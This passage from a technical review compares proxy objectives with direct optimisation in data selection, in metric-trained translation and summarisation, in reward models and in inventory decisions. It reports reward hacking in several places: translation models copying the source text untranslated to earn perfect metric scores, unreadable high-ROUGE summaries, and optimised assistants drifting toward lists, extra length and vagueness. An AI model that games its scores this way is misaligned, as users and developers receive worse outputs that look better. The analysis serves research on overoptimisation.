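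Copied test questions therefore probably explain little of the gain on RefinedWeb. Word matching can't detect rephrased questions, so the researchers did not clean Nemotron-CC, but the gains were similar on both pools. The checks are less informative about whether the model improved in general. A benchmark's training and test questions usually share a source and style, so documents that suit one will suit the other. A model can therefore specialise in the kind of question in a benchmark without overfitting to particular test questions, and the losses on the 39 benchmarks are evidence of specialisation.

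The standard filter was also developed using benchmarks. Its developers tried many sets of reference texts, trained models on the resulting selections, and kept the set whose models did well on benchmarks. They were optimising benchmark accuracy directly, though slowly and by hand. BETR never scores a document by benchmark accuracy, so on the ten benchmarks a proxy beat a filter that people had developed by direct optimisation. This does not show that proxies are better in general, because the two methods aimed at different sets of benchmarks and BETR's design also benefited from accuracy measurements on the ten.

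The 39 benchmarks probably favoured the standard filter. The researchers took them from the DCLM project's own evaluation suite, leaving out any that overlapped with the ten. If the filter's developers used much of the same suite for feedback, its score of 46.3 is not a result on held-out benchmarks. This could help explain why BETR gained so little when aimed at the 39.

The two versions of BETR differ in more than their targets. For the version targeting ten benchmarks, the researchers used equal numbers of examples from each benchmark and excluded test questions. For the version targeting 39, they used every available example, including test questions, without balancing the benchmarks. Including test questions probably made little difference, judging by the check on the ten benchmarks. The lack of balance could matter more, since a benchmark with many examples can have more influence on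 which documents are selected. Building both versions the same way would have allowed a fairer comparison of narrow and broad targeting.

### Matching word frequencies

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured similarity in a much simpler way, using only how often each word occurs. If Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark's text and P(w) is its share of the training text, the mismatch between them is

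cross-entropy = −(sum over words of Q(w) × log₂ P(w)).

Suppose a benchmark contains only two words, one making up 80 per cent of the text and the other 20 per cent. A corpus with the same shares has a cross-entropy of 0.72 bits, and a corpus that uses both words equally often has 1 bit. A lower number means a closer match. For each document, the researchers calculated how removing it would change the corpus's cross-entropy with the benchmarks. They then discarded the documents that raised the cross-entropy most, usually keeping 20 per cent.

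They targeted seven benchmarks together: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, SciQ, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SWAG. In one experiment they kept 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20 per cent of the DCLM corpus and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens of each selection. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose from 58.9 to 62.5 per cent as the selection became stricter, and its correlation with cross-entropy was −0.997. Scale can't explain this, because only the data differed between the models. The proxy was less informative on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, where accuracy rose by about 8 points for each bit of improvement in cross-entropy, compared with 14 on DCLM.

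Copied test questions again seem to account for only a small part of the gain. Kim and colleagues removed DCLM documents that shared any 13-word sequence with the benchmarks, repeated the selection and trained a new model. Its improvement over random selection was 3.4 points, down from 4.1.

To find out whether any benchmark-like text would help, the researchers also selected documents for three other benchmarks (BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA). They trained three models with 3.33 billion parameters on each selection and tested them on both groups of benchmarks.

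| Corpus | Documents selected for | Average on the seven | Average on the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | The seven | 66.3% | 59.4% |
| DCLM | The three | 61.3% | 59.6% |
| DCLM | Random selection | 63.0% | 58.4% |
| FineWeb-Edu | The seven | 64.6% | 53.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | The three | 61.1% | 54.5% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Random selection | 62.8% | 52.6% |

Selecting text for some benchmarks can lower scores on others, but it does not always do so. Selecting for the three lowered the average on the seven by 1.7 points on both corpora, which suggests that benchmark-like text is not useful in general. Selecting for the seven helped on both groups, and it did nearly as well on the three as selecting for the three directly. HellaSwag and SWAG supply 84 per cent of the words in the group of seven, and both describe everyday situations. Text that suits them may also suit SocialIQA and LAMBADA, though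 the researchers did not test this explanation.

Kim and colleagues also ran BETR with the same seven targets, an independent test of the reversal. In all four combinations of corpus and model size, BETR beat random selection on the targeted benchmarks by 0.4 to 4.1 points. On the average of four other benchmarks, the group of three plus CommonsenseQA, it was 3.1 to 5.2 points worse. Most of that loss came from LAMBADA, where BETR trailed by 10 to 19 points. On the other three, it stayed within 2.3 points of random selection. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and documents that resemble science questions probably contain little fiction. The earlier result, in which targeting ARC-Easy lowered the LAMBADA score by 8 points, fits this explanation.

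Two proxies can raise scores on the targeted benchmarks by about the same amount but have very different effects on other benchmarks. A developer choosing between them would miss this difference by measuring only the targets. For the smaller models trained on DCLM, BETR averaged 63.0 on the targeted benchmarks and the word-frequency filter averaged 62.5. On the four other benchmarks, BETR averaged 41.4 and the word-frequency filter 46.2, close to the 46.6 from random selection.

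### Which benchmark to aim at

A third way to score documents is to measure whether training on them lowers the loss on a chosen text. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two small models. One gives each document a weight, and the other, a stand-in for the large model, trains on the weighted documents. The method then adjusts the weights so that further training should lower the stand-in's loss on a validation set. After many rounds, the researchers score the whole corpus and keep the top 20 per cent. Validation loss is still a proxy for benchmark accuracy, but unlike similarity, it reflects what a model learns from the documents.

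They compared four validation sets: LAMBADA, ARC-Easy, PIQA and the reading test SQuAD. For each one they selected documents from C4, trained a model with 410 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, and tested it on nine benchmarks. LAMBADA gave the best average, 1.15 points above random selection, even though the nine benchmarks include ARC-Easy and PIQA but not LAMBADA. Combining all four sets gave an average of 44.1 per cent, compared with 44.7 in the standard run with LAMBADA.

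The evidence for this ordering is weak. Hao and colleagues give a standard error of 1.3 points for the average, which appears to be the mean of the errors on the nine tasks. If the tasks are independent, the error of the average is closer to 0.4 points. Even then, a gap of 0.6 points between two models could easily arise by chance, before allowing for noise in training. They also point out that BoolQ, which has only yes-or-no answers, strongly affects their averages. A change of 5 points on BoolQ alone would move the nine-task average by almost 0.6.

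LAMBADA's success here is surprising, because it was the worst of the ten single targets for BETR. The difference in test benchmarks does not explain this, because on the six that both studies used, the BETR model aimed at LAMBADA still averaged only 63.8 per cent, more than four points below the model trained on unfiltered text. The scoring method may be the reason. Similarity to LAMBADA favours text that reads like its passages, while the loss on LAMBADA can favour any document that helps a model follow a long passage. But the BETR models were also 17 times larger and trained on a different corpus, so testing this explanation would require comparing both scoring methods on the same corpus and at the same model size.

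## Training a model on its score: translation, summarisation and reward models

Besides selecting documents, developers can train a model on the score of its own outputs. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have done this with automatic metrics and then asked people to judge the outputs. Their experiments therefore show whether the score rose and whether the outputs improved.

### How to train on a score without a slope

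Although BLEU has no useful gradient, the expected score does. This is the average score of everything the model might write, weighted by probability:

expected score = sum over outputs y of p(y) × r(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of output y and r(y) is its score. When the parameters change slightly, r(y) stays fixed but p(y) shifts smoothly. The slope of p equals p times the slope of log p, so the gradient becomes an average over the model's own outputs:

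gradient = average over sampled outputs of (r(y) − b) × gradient of log p(y)

To follow this gradient, the developer samples outputs, scores them, and makes each one more or less probable according to how far its score is above or below the baseline b, which is usually an average score. Subtracting b doesn't change the gradient on average, but it reduces the noise from sampling. Without it, a poor output with a small positive score would become more probable whenever the model sampled it.

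Suppose a model can produce only two translations of a sentence. It writes A, which scores 0.2, 60 per cent of the time and B, which scores 0.7, 40 per cent of the time. The expected score is 0.40, so A is 0.2 below that and B is 0.3 above it. Language models compute probabilities by exponentiating one number for each option and dividing each result by their sum. A gradient step of size 1 on the expected score lowers A's number by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and raises B's by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The probabilities become about 54 and 46 per cent, and the expected score rises to 0.43.

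Ordinary likelihood training raises the probability of a reference translation written by a person. It doesn't expose the model to its own mistakes, so it doesn't explicitly train the model to rank a nearly correct translation above nonsense, whereas training on the score does.

### Human ratings of models trained on BLEU and ROUGE

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early large-scale test of this method. The researchers trained translation models on the ordinary loss until the models stopped improving, then refined them with a version of BLEU designed for single sentences. This is direct optimisation if BLEU is the target. The baseline was the mean score of 15 sampled translations, and the researchers kept a small share of the ordinary loss in the objective to stabilise training.

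For English to French, the average BLEU of eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development set, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training, but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set.

The researchers then combined the eight French models and asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6. Refinement had raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations scored 4.82. An older kind of translation system had a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, so between the two kinds of system, ratings rose by about 0.18 per point of BLEU. At that rate the refinement should have added about 0.14. BLEU had risen along with a large improvement in quality, but training on it to raise it further did not visibly improve the translations. The researchers note that the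 sample and the BLEU gain were both small, so this isn't evidence of harm. They still left the method out of their experiments on Google's production data.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found a clearer conflict. Their target was ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. For each news article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable token. The second summary's score served as the baseline:

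loss = (r(most probable) − r(sampled)) × log p(sampled)

Minimising this loss makes the sampled summary more probable if it scores higher than the other one. The researchers compared likelihood training, training on ROUGE, and a mixture of both. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
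| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries, which often ended in fragments. One summary ended in isolated words such as "In" and "And" but had a ROUGE-1 of 50.0, against 41.6 for the likelihood model's summary of the same article. Direct optimisation was therefore best for a developer who wanted only a high ROUGE score, but ROUGE was a proxy for summary quality, and combining it with likelihood gave better summaries than using either alone. The likelihood term probably helped because it penalises unnatural sentences, which barely lower the ROUGE score.

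### A metric that agrees with people can still be a poor objective

One response to these results would be to train on a metric that agrees better with human judgement. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) had already tested this in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. They used an older kind of translation system, which ranks candidate translations by adding up a few weighted features, 14 for Chinese to English and 16 for Arabic to English. They set the weights with a search that tries different values and keeps those with the best score, so it doesn't need a gradient.

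They tuned systems to BLEU and to several alternatives. TERp counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, allowing for synonyms and reordered phrases. METEOR matches individual words and also accepts synonyms. Earlier studies had found that both agreed with human judgement better than BLEU did.

People nevertheless preferred the Chinese-to-English system tuned to BLEU over the one tuned to TERp on 57.5 per cent of 200 sentences. For Arabic, they preferred the system tuned to BLEU over one tuned to a version of METEOR fitted to human rankings on 62 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant, but most of the others were not, including the one between BLEU and TERp for Arabic.

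Part of the problem was that some metrics were hard to optimise. When Cer and colleagues repeated the tuning five times from different starting points, the BLEU scores of the systems tuned to TERp had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for those tuned to BLEU. The systems also seemed unable to use the metric's allowance for reordering, since tuning to a simpler edit count without that allowance worked about as well.

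A developer who cares only about one metric may do better by tuning to another. On the Chinese test set, the system tuned to standard BLEU, which counts sequences of up to four words, scored 31.8. A system tuned to a version that counts sequences of up to three words scored 32.5 on standard BLEU. Variation between runs could explain that gap. But systems tuned to longer sequences also did best on the training sentences and lost their lead on new ones, which the researchers saw as a sign that rewarding longer sequences encouraged overfitting.

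### Learned translation metrics

Many newer translation metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. Some can score a translation without a reference, which lets developers train translation models on any text in the source language. These metrics closely resemble reward models, which are trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports a test in which each model had to pick the translation people had rated higher. CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, did about as well as the two best reward models on German and better on Chinese.

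Such a metric can be exploited even if it agrees well with ratings. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that leading metrics could give high scores to translations in the wrong language or with invented content. When they trained language models on these scores, some models learned to copy the source sentence untranslated, which a metric could give a perfect score.

The researchers added two checks to the reward. One measures whether the words of the source and the translation correspond, and the other gives the lowest possible score to a translation in the wrong language. Training on the combined reward raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score from 57.3 to 67.0, as judged by a separate language model. These checks address failures the researchers had already noticed, and with further training the model could still learn to exploit others.

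Google trained its TranslateGemma models on a combination of five scores, according to its *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). The scores included a learned metric called MetricX, a word-overlap score and a model that flags unnatural phrasing. Before this stage, Google had fine-tuned the models on translations that included the best of 128 samples according to MetricX. The table compares the results with those of Gemma 3, the model Google started from. The human error scores are averages over ten language pairs, and lower is better for both these and MetricX.

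| Model | MetricX, 55 language pairs | COMET22, 55 language pairs | Human error score, ten language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.43 |
| TranslateGemma, 27 billion | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.85 |
| TranslateGemma, 12 billion | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.94 |

Human raters confirmed that the larger model had improved, but their error score fell by only 9 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for MetricX. Translations improved for seven of the ten language pairs, stayed about the same for the two into German, and got worse from Japanese to English, mainly because of mistranslated names.

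The smaller model beat the larger Gemma 3 on both automatic metrics, including COMET22, which Google had not used as a reward. But professional translators found more serious or more frequent errors in its output on average, and it did worse on seven of the ten language pairs. The automatic and human tests used different texts and languages, which could explain some of the reversal. Google also doesn't separate the effect of training on the scores from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

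*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this kind of problem metric interference, which arises when developers use the same metric, or a related one, to improve a system and to evaluate it. It can happen without training on the metric, for example when a system generates several translations and outputs the highest-scoring one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that did this, and said that human ratings would replace that ranking.

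### How far a developer can push a reward model

Researchers can study the same problem more precisely with reward models. The target is human preference, and the reward model is a proxy for it. Optimising the target directly would require a person to judge every batch of outputs throughout training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, so that they could measure the target as often as they liked. They used the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's outputs against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

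They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved from where they started. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In best-of-n, the model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly that gain is followed by over-optimisation, where the gold score falls while the proxy score continues to rise.

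For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.0 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to about 148 responses per question. Choosing from more responses lowers the score, and at d = 4 the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 responses and confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, reached higher gold scores.

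Random noise in the proxy would not by itself produce such a peak. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the proxy score is real on average. The gold score should therefore keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. The decline suggests that the proxy's errors become larger or more systematic for the unusual outputs that optimisation finds. The peak also appears in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too.

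More preference data raises the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved an upper bound in a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given question. The data limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of many draws from a normal distribution grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by 21 per cent. Increasing K beyond this limit gains nothing in theory and risks over-optimisation in practice. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve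 of this form fitted the results with an R-squared of 0.97 to 0.99.

### When reward models are equally accurate

The Apple study's premise was that many proxies predict the target about equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) created almost exactly this situation with reward models. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with three billion parameters, predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

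The models agreed much less about which output was best. When two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43 per cent of the time if they shared a pretrained model, and 26 per cent if they didn't. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since several summaries could be about equally good. But a reward model also overrated the summaries it picked. By its own scores, picking the best of 64 improved the summaries by 2.21 points on average. When reward models with different pretraining scored the same summaries, the improvement was 1.68 points, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model that picked them.

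Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation. The two results are compatible, because reward models can lead to equally good outputs on average while making different errors. In that case a developer has no reason to prefer one of them but may gain by combining them.

### What averaging can and cannot correct

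Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to choose the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original model. The chosen summary won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five that had the same pretraining, and 90.0 per cent with five that had different pretraining.

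The benefit was larger under stronger optimisation. The researchers also trained a chat assistant by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for the assistant's answers when they trained the assistant on their smallest reward models.

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
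|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

With the strongest penalty, the three rewards gave nearly the same result. As the penalty weakened, the single reward model failed first, and the more varied average held up best, though it too eventually declined. A developer who compares proxies under light optimisation may therefore learn little about how they will behave under heavy optimisation.

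Averaging helps only with errors that the models don't share. If each model's error is a shared part with variance S plus an independent part with variance U, the average of m models has an error variance of

S + U/m

With S and U both equal to 0.5, five models reduce the variance from 1.0 to 0.6, but adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for optimisation. As an ensemble grows, the optimised model approaches the one that is best under the reward models' average score, which includes any bias they share.

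Eisenstein and colleagues found several such biases. About 8 per cent of the answers in the assistant's preference data were in list form, but after training on the averaged reward, around 50 per cent of the assistant's own answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. All five reward models gave these changes high scores, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the biases.

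The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of these biases. When the researchers used a general-purpose language model as the judge instead, they saw more cases where further optimisation lowered quality.

These experiments support combining similar proxies as an alternative to choosing one of them or optimising the target directly. If the proxies' errors are partly independent, a developer can do this without collecting more human judgements. Patel and colleagues also found that combinations of proxies worked better than single ones for ranking reasoning models.

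### Checkable answers and training on the best outputs

For mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests, developers can compute correctness automatically for every output. Training on correctness is now standard for such tasks. It avoids the main weakness of a reward model because training uses the same scoring rule as the benchmark. The rule can still be incomplete, since a wrong program may pass weak tests and a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

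A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Liu and colleagues also used for translation. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the developer compares each reward with the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct and correct answers earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6, so training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

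If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Small models posed a similar problem in forecasting, where their near-zero accuracy gave no information. A model that fails every attempt can still learn something from likelihood training on a worked solution. Developers therefore have good reason to start with a proxy loss and switch to training on correctness once the model solves some of the problems.

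Training on the score can also closely resemble likelihood training. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and there is no baseline, the gradient of the expected score raises the log-probability of the correct samples, which is likelihood training on the model's own correct solutions. The methods differ in whether wrong answers also affect the update, and in how often the developer draws new samples from the improving model.

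Liu and colleagues compared these two ways of using a score on translation, which lacks checkable answers. Both methods used the reward with the added checks and started from the same eight-billion-parameter model. For likelihood training, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on it. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with new samples throughout training. They tested both models on new sentences in 1,414 language directions. Higher is better for every metric in the table, including MetricX, which they report as a negative number.

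| Training | spBLEU (word overlap) | xCOMET (learned) | MetricX (learned, part of the reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| Likelihood on the best of 32 samples | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |

Reinforcement learning did better on all three metrics. Likelihood training achieved 70 per cent of reinforcement learning's gain in word overlap, but only 36 per cent of its gain on each of the two learned metrics, MetricX and xCOMET. Since MetricX was part of the reward and xCOMET is a similar kind of metric, some of the larger lead on these two may reflect metric interference rather than better translations. The training objective also wasn't the only difference between the methods, because the likelihood model learned from one fixed set of samples while reinforcement learning used fresh ones. Repeating the likelihood model's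 sampling and fine-tuning several times would show how much of the remaining advantage came from fresh samples.

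## What is proved about a related choice in operations research

Few of the experiments on language models change only the objective, so it is often hard to say why a proxy did better or worse. In operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how much to stock or which route to take, researchers have proved when each option in a similar choice does better.

Suppose a firm has to decide how much of a product to stock before it knows the demand. It has records of past demand and a model, which here means a family of probability distributions with parameters to estimate. One approach, which operations researchers call estimate-then-optimise, is to choose the parameters that make the past data most likely, then work out the best stock for the fitted model. In the alternative, integrated estimation-optimisation, the firm works out how much it would stock under each setting of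 the parameters and what that stock would have cost on the past data, then keeps the setting with the lowest average cost.

Here the final cost is the target and likelihood is the proxy. Integrated estimation is direct optimisation through fitting, or direct fitting for short. The firm could also skip the model and pick the stock level that would have cost least on the past data.

### When the model is right

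Suppose that each unit of unmet demand costs the firm 9 and each unsold unit costs 1. Let F(w) be the probability that demand is at most w. One more unit of stock goes unsold with probability F(w), costing 1, and otherwise prevents a shortage, saving 9. The expected cost therefore changes by

F(w) − 9 × (1 − F(w)) = 10 × F(w) − 9

for each extra unit. This is zero when F(w) is 0.9, so the firm should stock the 90th percentile of demand.

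Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare, and the firm's model is exponential too. The only parameter is the mean, m. Demand exceeds w with probability e^(−w/m), so the 90th percentile is m × log 10, or 2.303m.

With n past observations, the most likely value of m is their average, which has a variance of m²/n. The firm multiplies it by 2.303, so the variance of its stock is

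2.303² × m²/n = 5.3 × m²/n.

In direct fitting, the firm tries every value of m and checks the cost of stocking 2.303m. Since m can be any positive number, so can the stock, and the exponential model no longer restricts the choice. The firm ends up with the stock that would have cost least on the past data, which is the 90th percentile of the sample. In large samples, the variance of a sample percentile is p(1 − p)/(n × f²), where p is 0.9 and f is the probability density of demand at that point. Here f is 0.1/m, so the variance is

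0.09 / (n × 0.01/m²) = 9 × m²/n.

Regret is the amount by which a decision's expected cost exceeds that of the best decision. Near the best stock, it is half the curvature of the cost times the squared error in the stock. The curvature, 10 × f, is 1/m for both methods, so expected regret is about 4.5m/n for direct fitting, which is about 70 per cent more than the 2.65m/n for the other method. With mean demand of 100 units and 100 observations, the regrets are 4.5 and 2.65, compared with a minimum cost of 230.

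Likelihood does better because it uses all the data. If demand is exponential, even days with low demand help to estimate the 90th percentile. The sample percentile depends mainly on the observations near the top.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that this ordering holds for a wide class of problems. They assume that the observations are independent and come from one distribution, that the firm knows the cost function, and that costs and decisions vary smoothly with the parameters. If the model family contains the true distribution and there is enough data, maximum likelihood does at least as well as direct fitting, which does at least as well as using no model. This holds for average regret, and regret is also no more likely to exceed any given threshold under maximum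 likelihood than under direct fitting. The proof relies on the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical limit on how precise an estimate can be, which maximum likelihood reaches in large samples.

The theorem concerns large samples, but the researchers saw the same order with 10 to 50 observations. In one simulation, the firm stocked five products, and a single unknown parameter set the mean demand for all of them. Direct fitting then differs from using no model, because all five stock levels depend on the shared parameter.

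Estimating first and optimising afterwards is therefore not a weakness in itself, though errors can compound between the two steps, as they did in some scaling forecasts.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose instead that demand is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, measured in thousands of units, while the firm still assumes that it is exponential. With plenty of data, likelihood settles on the true mean, 0.5, and the firm stocks 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.15. Demand never exceeds 1, so there is never a shortage. The expected cost is the average surplus:

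1.15 − 0.5 = 0.65.

Direct fitting finds the true 90th percentile, 0.9. The average surplus is then 0.9²/2 = 0.405 and the average shortage is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, which gives an expected cost of

1 × 0.405 + 9 × 0.005 = 0.45.

More data will not close this gap. To stock 0.9, the direct method must set the exponential mean to 0.39, well below the real average demand of 0.5, so the resulting model describes demand less well but leads to the best decision.

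The two settings fit the data almost equally well, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.31 for a mean of 0.5 and 0.34 for a mean of 0.39. Yet the better-fitting setting costs the firm about 45 per cent more, a difference the firm would have no reason to expect from the likelihoods. But the firm could discover that its exponential model fits poorly by comparing it with other families, since a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 would score 0.

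Elmachtoub and colleagues' 2023 theorem for wrong models matches this example. As the data grow, the regret from likelihood settles at or above the regret from direct fitting. Using no model does best, because its regret shrinks to zero. The theorem allows ties, so a wrong model does not always make likelihood worse than direct fitting. If demand were not exponential but its 90th percentile were still 2.303 times its mean, likelihood would lead to the right stock.

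### How wrong the model has to be

Real models are never exactly right, and under these two theorems even a tiny error in the model can reverse the order once there is enough data. But in practice, the order depends on how large the error is compared with the noise.

Suppose again that demand has a mean of 100 units, but that its distribution is not quite exponential, so the stock chosen by likelihood fitting converges to a level 10 units from the best. If everything else stays roughly the same, the expected regret is about 265/n + 0.5 for likelihood fitting and 450/n for direct fitting.

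| Past observations | Expected regret, likelihood | Expected regret, direct fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| 370 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The firm does better to use likelihood when it has fewer than about 370 observations, even though its model is wrong, and to fit directly when it has more. Halving the model's error to 5 units would raise the crossover to about 1,480 observations, because the squared bias would fall to a quarter of its value.

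Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this trade-off in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*. They let the model's error shrink as the data grow and compared it with the sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√n. If the error is much smaller than the noise, likelihood has the lowest regret, followed by direct fitting and then using no model. If it is much larger, the order reverses. When the two are of similar size, likelihood has the lowest variance and the highest bias, using no model has the highest variance and almost no bias, and direct fitting lies between them on both. Which method has the lowest regret then depends on the problem. In their stocking simulations, direct fitting had the lowest regret in this middle range.

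They also describe a kind of model error that does little harm. If the true distribution differs from the model in a way that is, to a first approximation, equivalent to a change in the model's parameters, maximum likelihood fitting adjusts for it and the bias is negligible. So a developer who knows a proxy is imperfect still has to check whether its particular faults would change the decision.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) splits the regret into three parts: a constant, a part that shrinks like 1/√n, and a part that shrinks like 1/n. Direct fitting does at least as well as likelihood on the first two, whatever the model. Likelihood can do better only on the third, which is the smallest in large samples, and the paper proves that it does so when the model is right or nearly right.

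The uniform example shows where the middle part comes from. At a stock of 1.15, each extra unit adds a full unit of surplus, so any error in the estimated mean directly changes the cost. With 100 observations, the cost typically varies by about 0.07 around 0.65. Direct fitting aims at the lowest point of the cost curve, where the curve is flat, so a small error in the stock barely changes the cost. With the same 100 observations, this error adds less than 0.005 on average to the minimum cost of 0.45.

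### Linear costs and better models

In some problems the objective is proportional to the uncertain quantities, as when a driver wants the route with the shortest expected travel time. For such problems, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) found in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that the advantage of predicting first can grow with the amount of data.

In the simplest example, a decision-maker sees a number x and chooses between two actions. One is better when x is above a threshold and the other when it is below, and the past data contain noisy measurements of the difference in cost between them. The proxy method estimates the threshold by averaging all the measurements. The direct method looks for the threshold that would have given the lowest total cost on the past data. It cannot distinguish between two thresholds in the same gap between neighbouring values of x, because they would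 have led to identical decisions. In simulations, regret fell roughly like 1/n for the proxy method and 1/n^(2/3) for the direct one. Cutting regret to a tenth would therefore take 10 times as much data with the proxy method and about 32 times as much with the direct one.

The proof again requires that the model family contain the truth, and that near-ties between the best and next-best options be uncommon. Without a limit on near-ties, the guaranteed error bounds for both methods shrink at about the same rate, 1/√n.

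Hu, Kallus and Mao then simulated a driver crossing a grid of 40 road segments, whose travel costs depended on five observed features in a complicated way. Minimising the decision cost exactly was too hard to compute, so they trained the direct method on a smoother substitute. With the right formula for travel costs, predicting first did better. With a formula that was too simple, the direct method did better, but its decisions could still be poor. With a flexible model that could approximate many formulas, predicting first did almost as well as with the right formula, and better than training the same model directly.

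A firm with a bad proxy can therefore improve the proxy instead of abandoning it. In the uniform example, it could model demand as uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that maximum would be the largest demand so far, and the firm would stock 90 per cent of it. With 100 observations, this stock would typically be about 0.01 from the best, while the sample percentile would be about 0.03 from it.

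Elmachtoub and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model flexible enough to include the truth may have many parameters, which makes the estimates noisy when data are scarce. A smaller model can then lead to better decisions even though it is wrong.

### When the proxy leaves out what matters

More data and better models do not help if the proxy discards information that the decision depends on. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem by assuming perfect predictions. In its version of the proxy method, the firm predicts the average of each uncertain quantity and then optimises as if those averages were certain.

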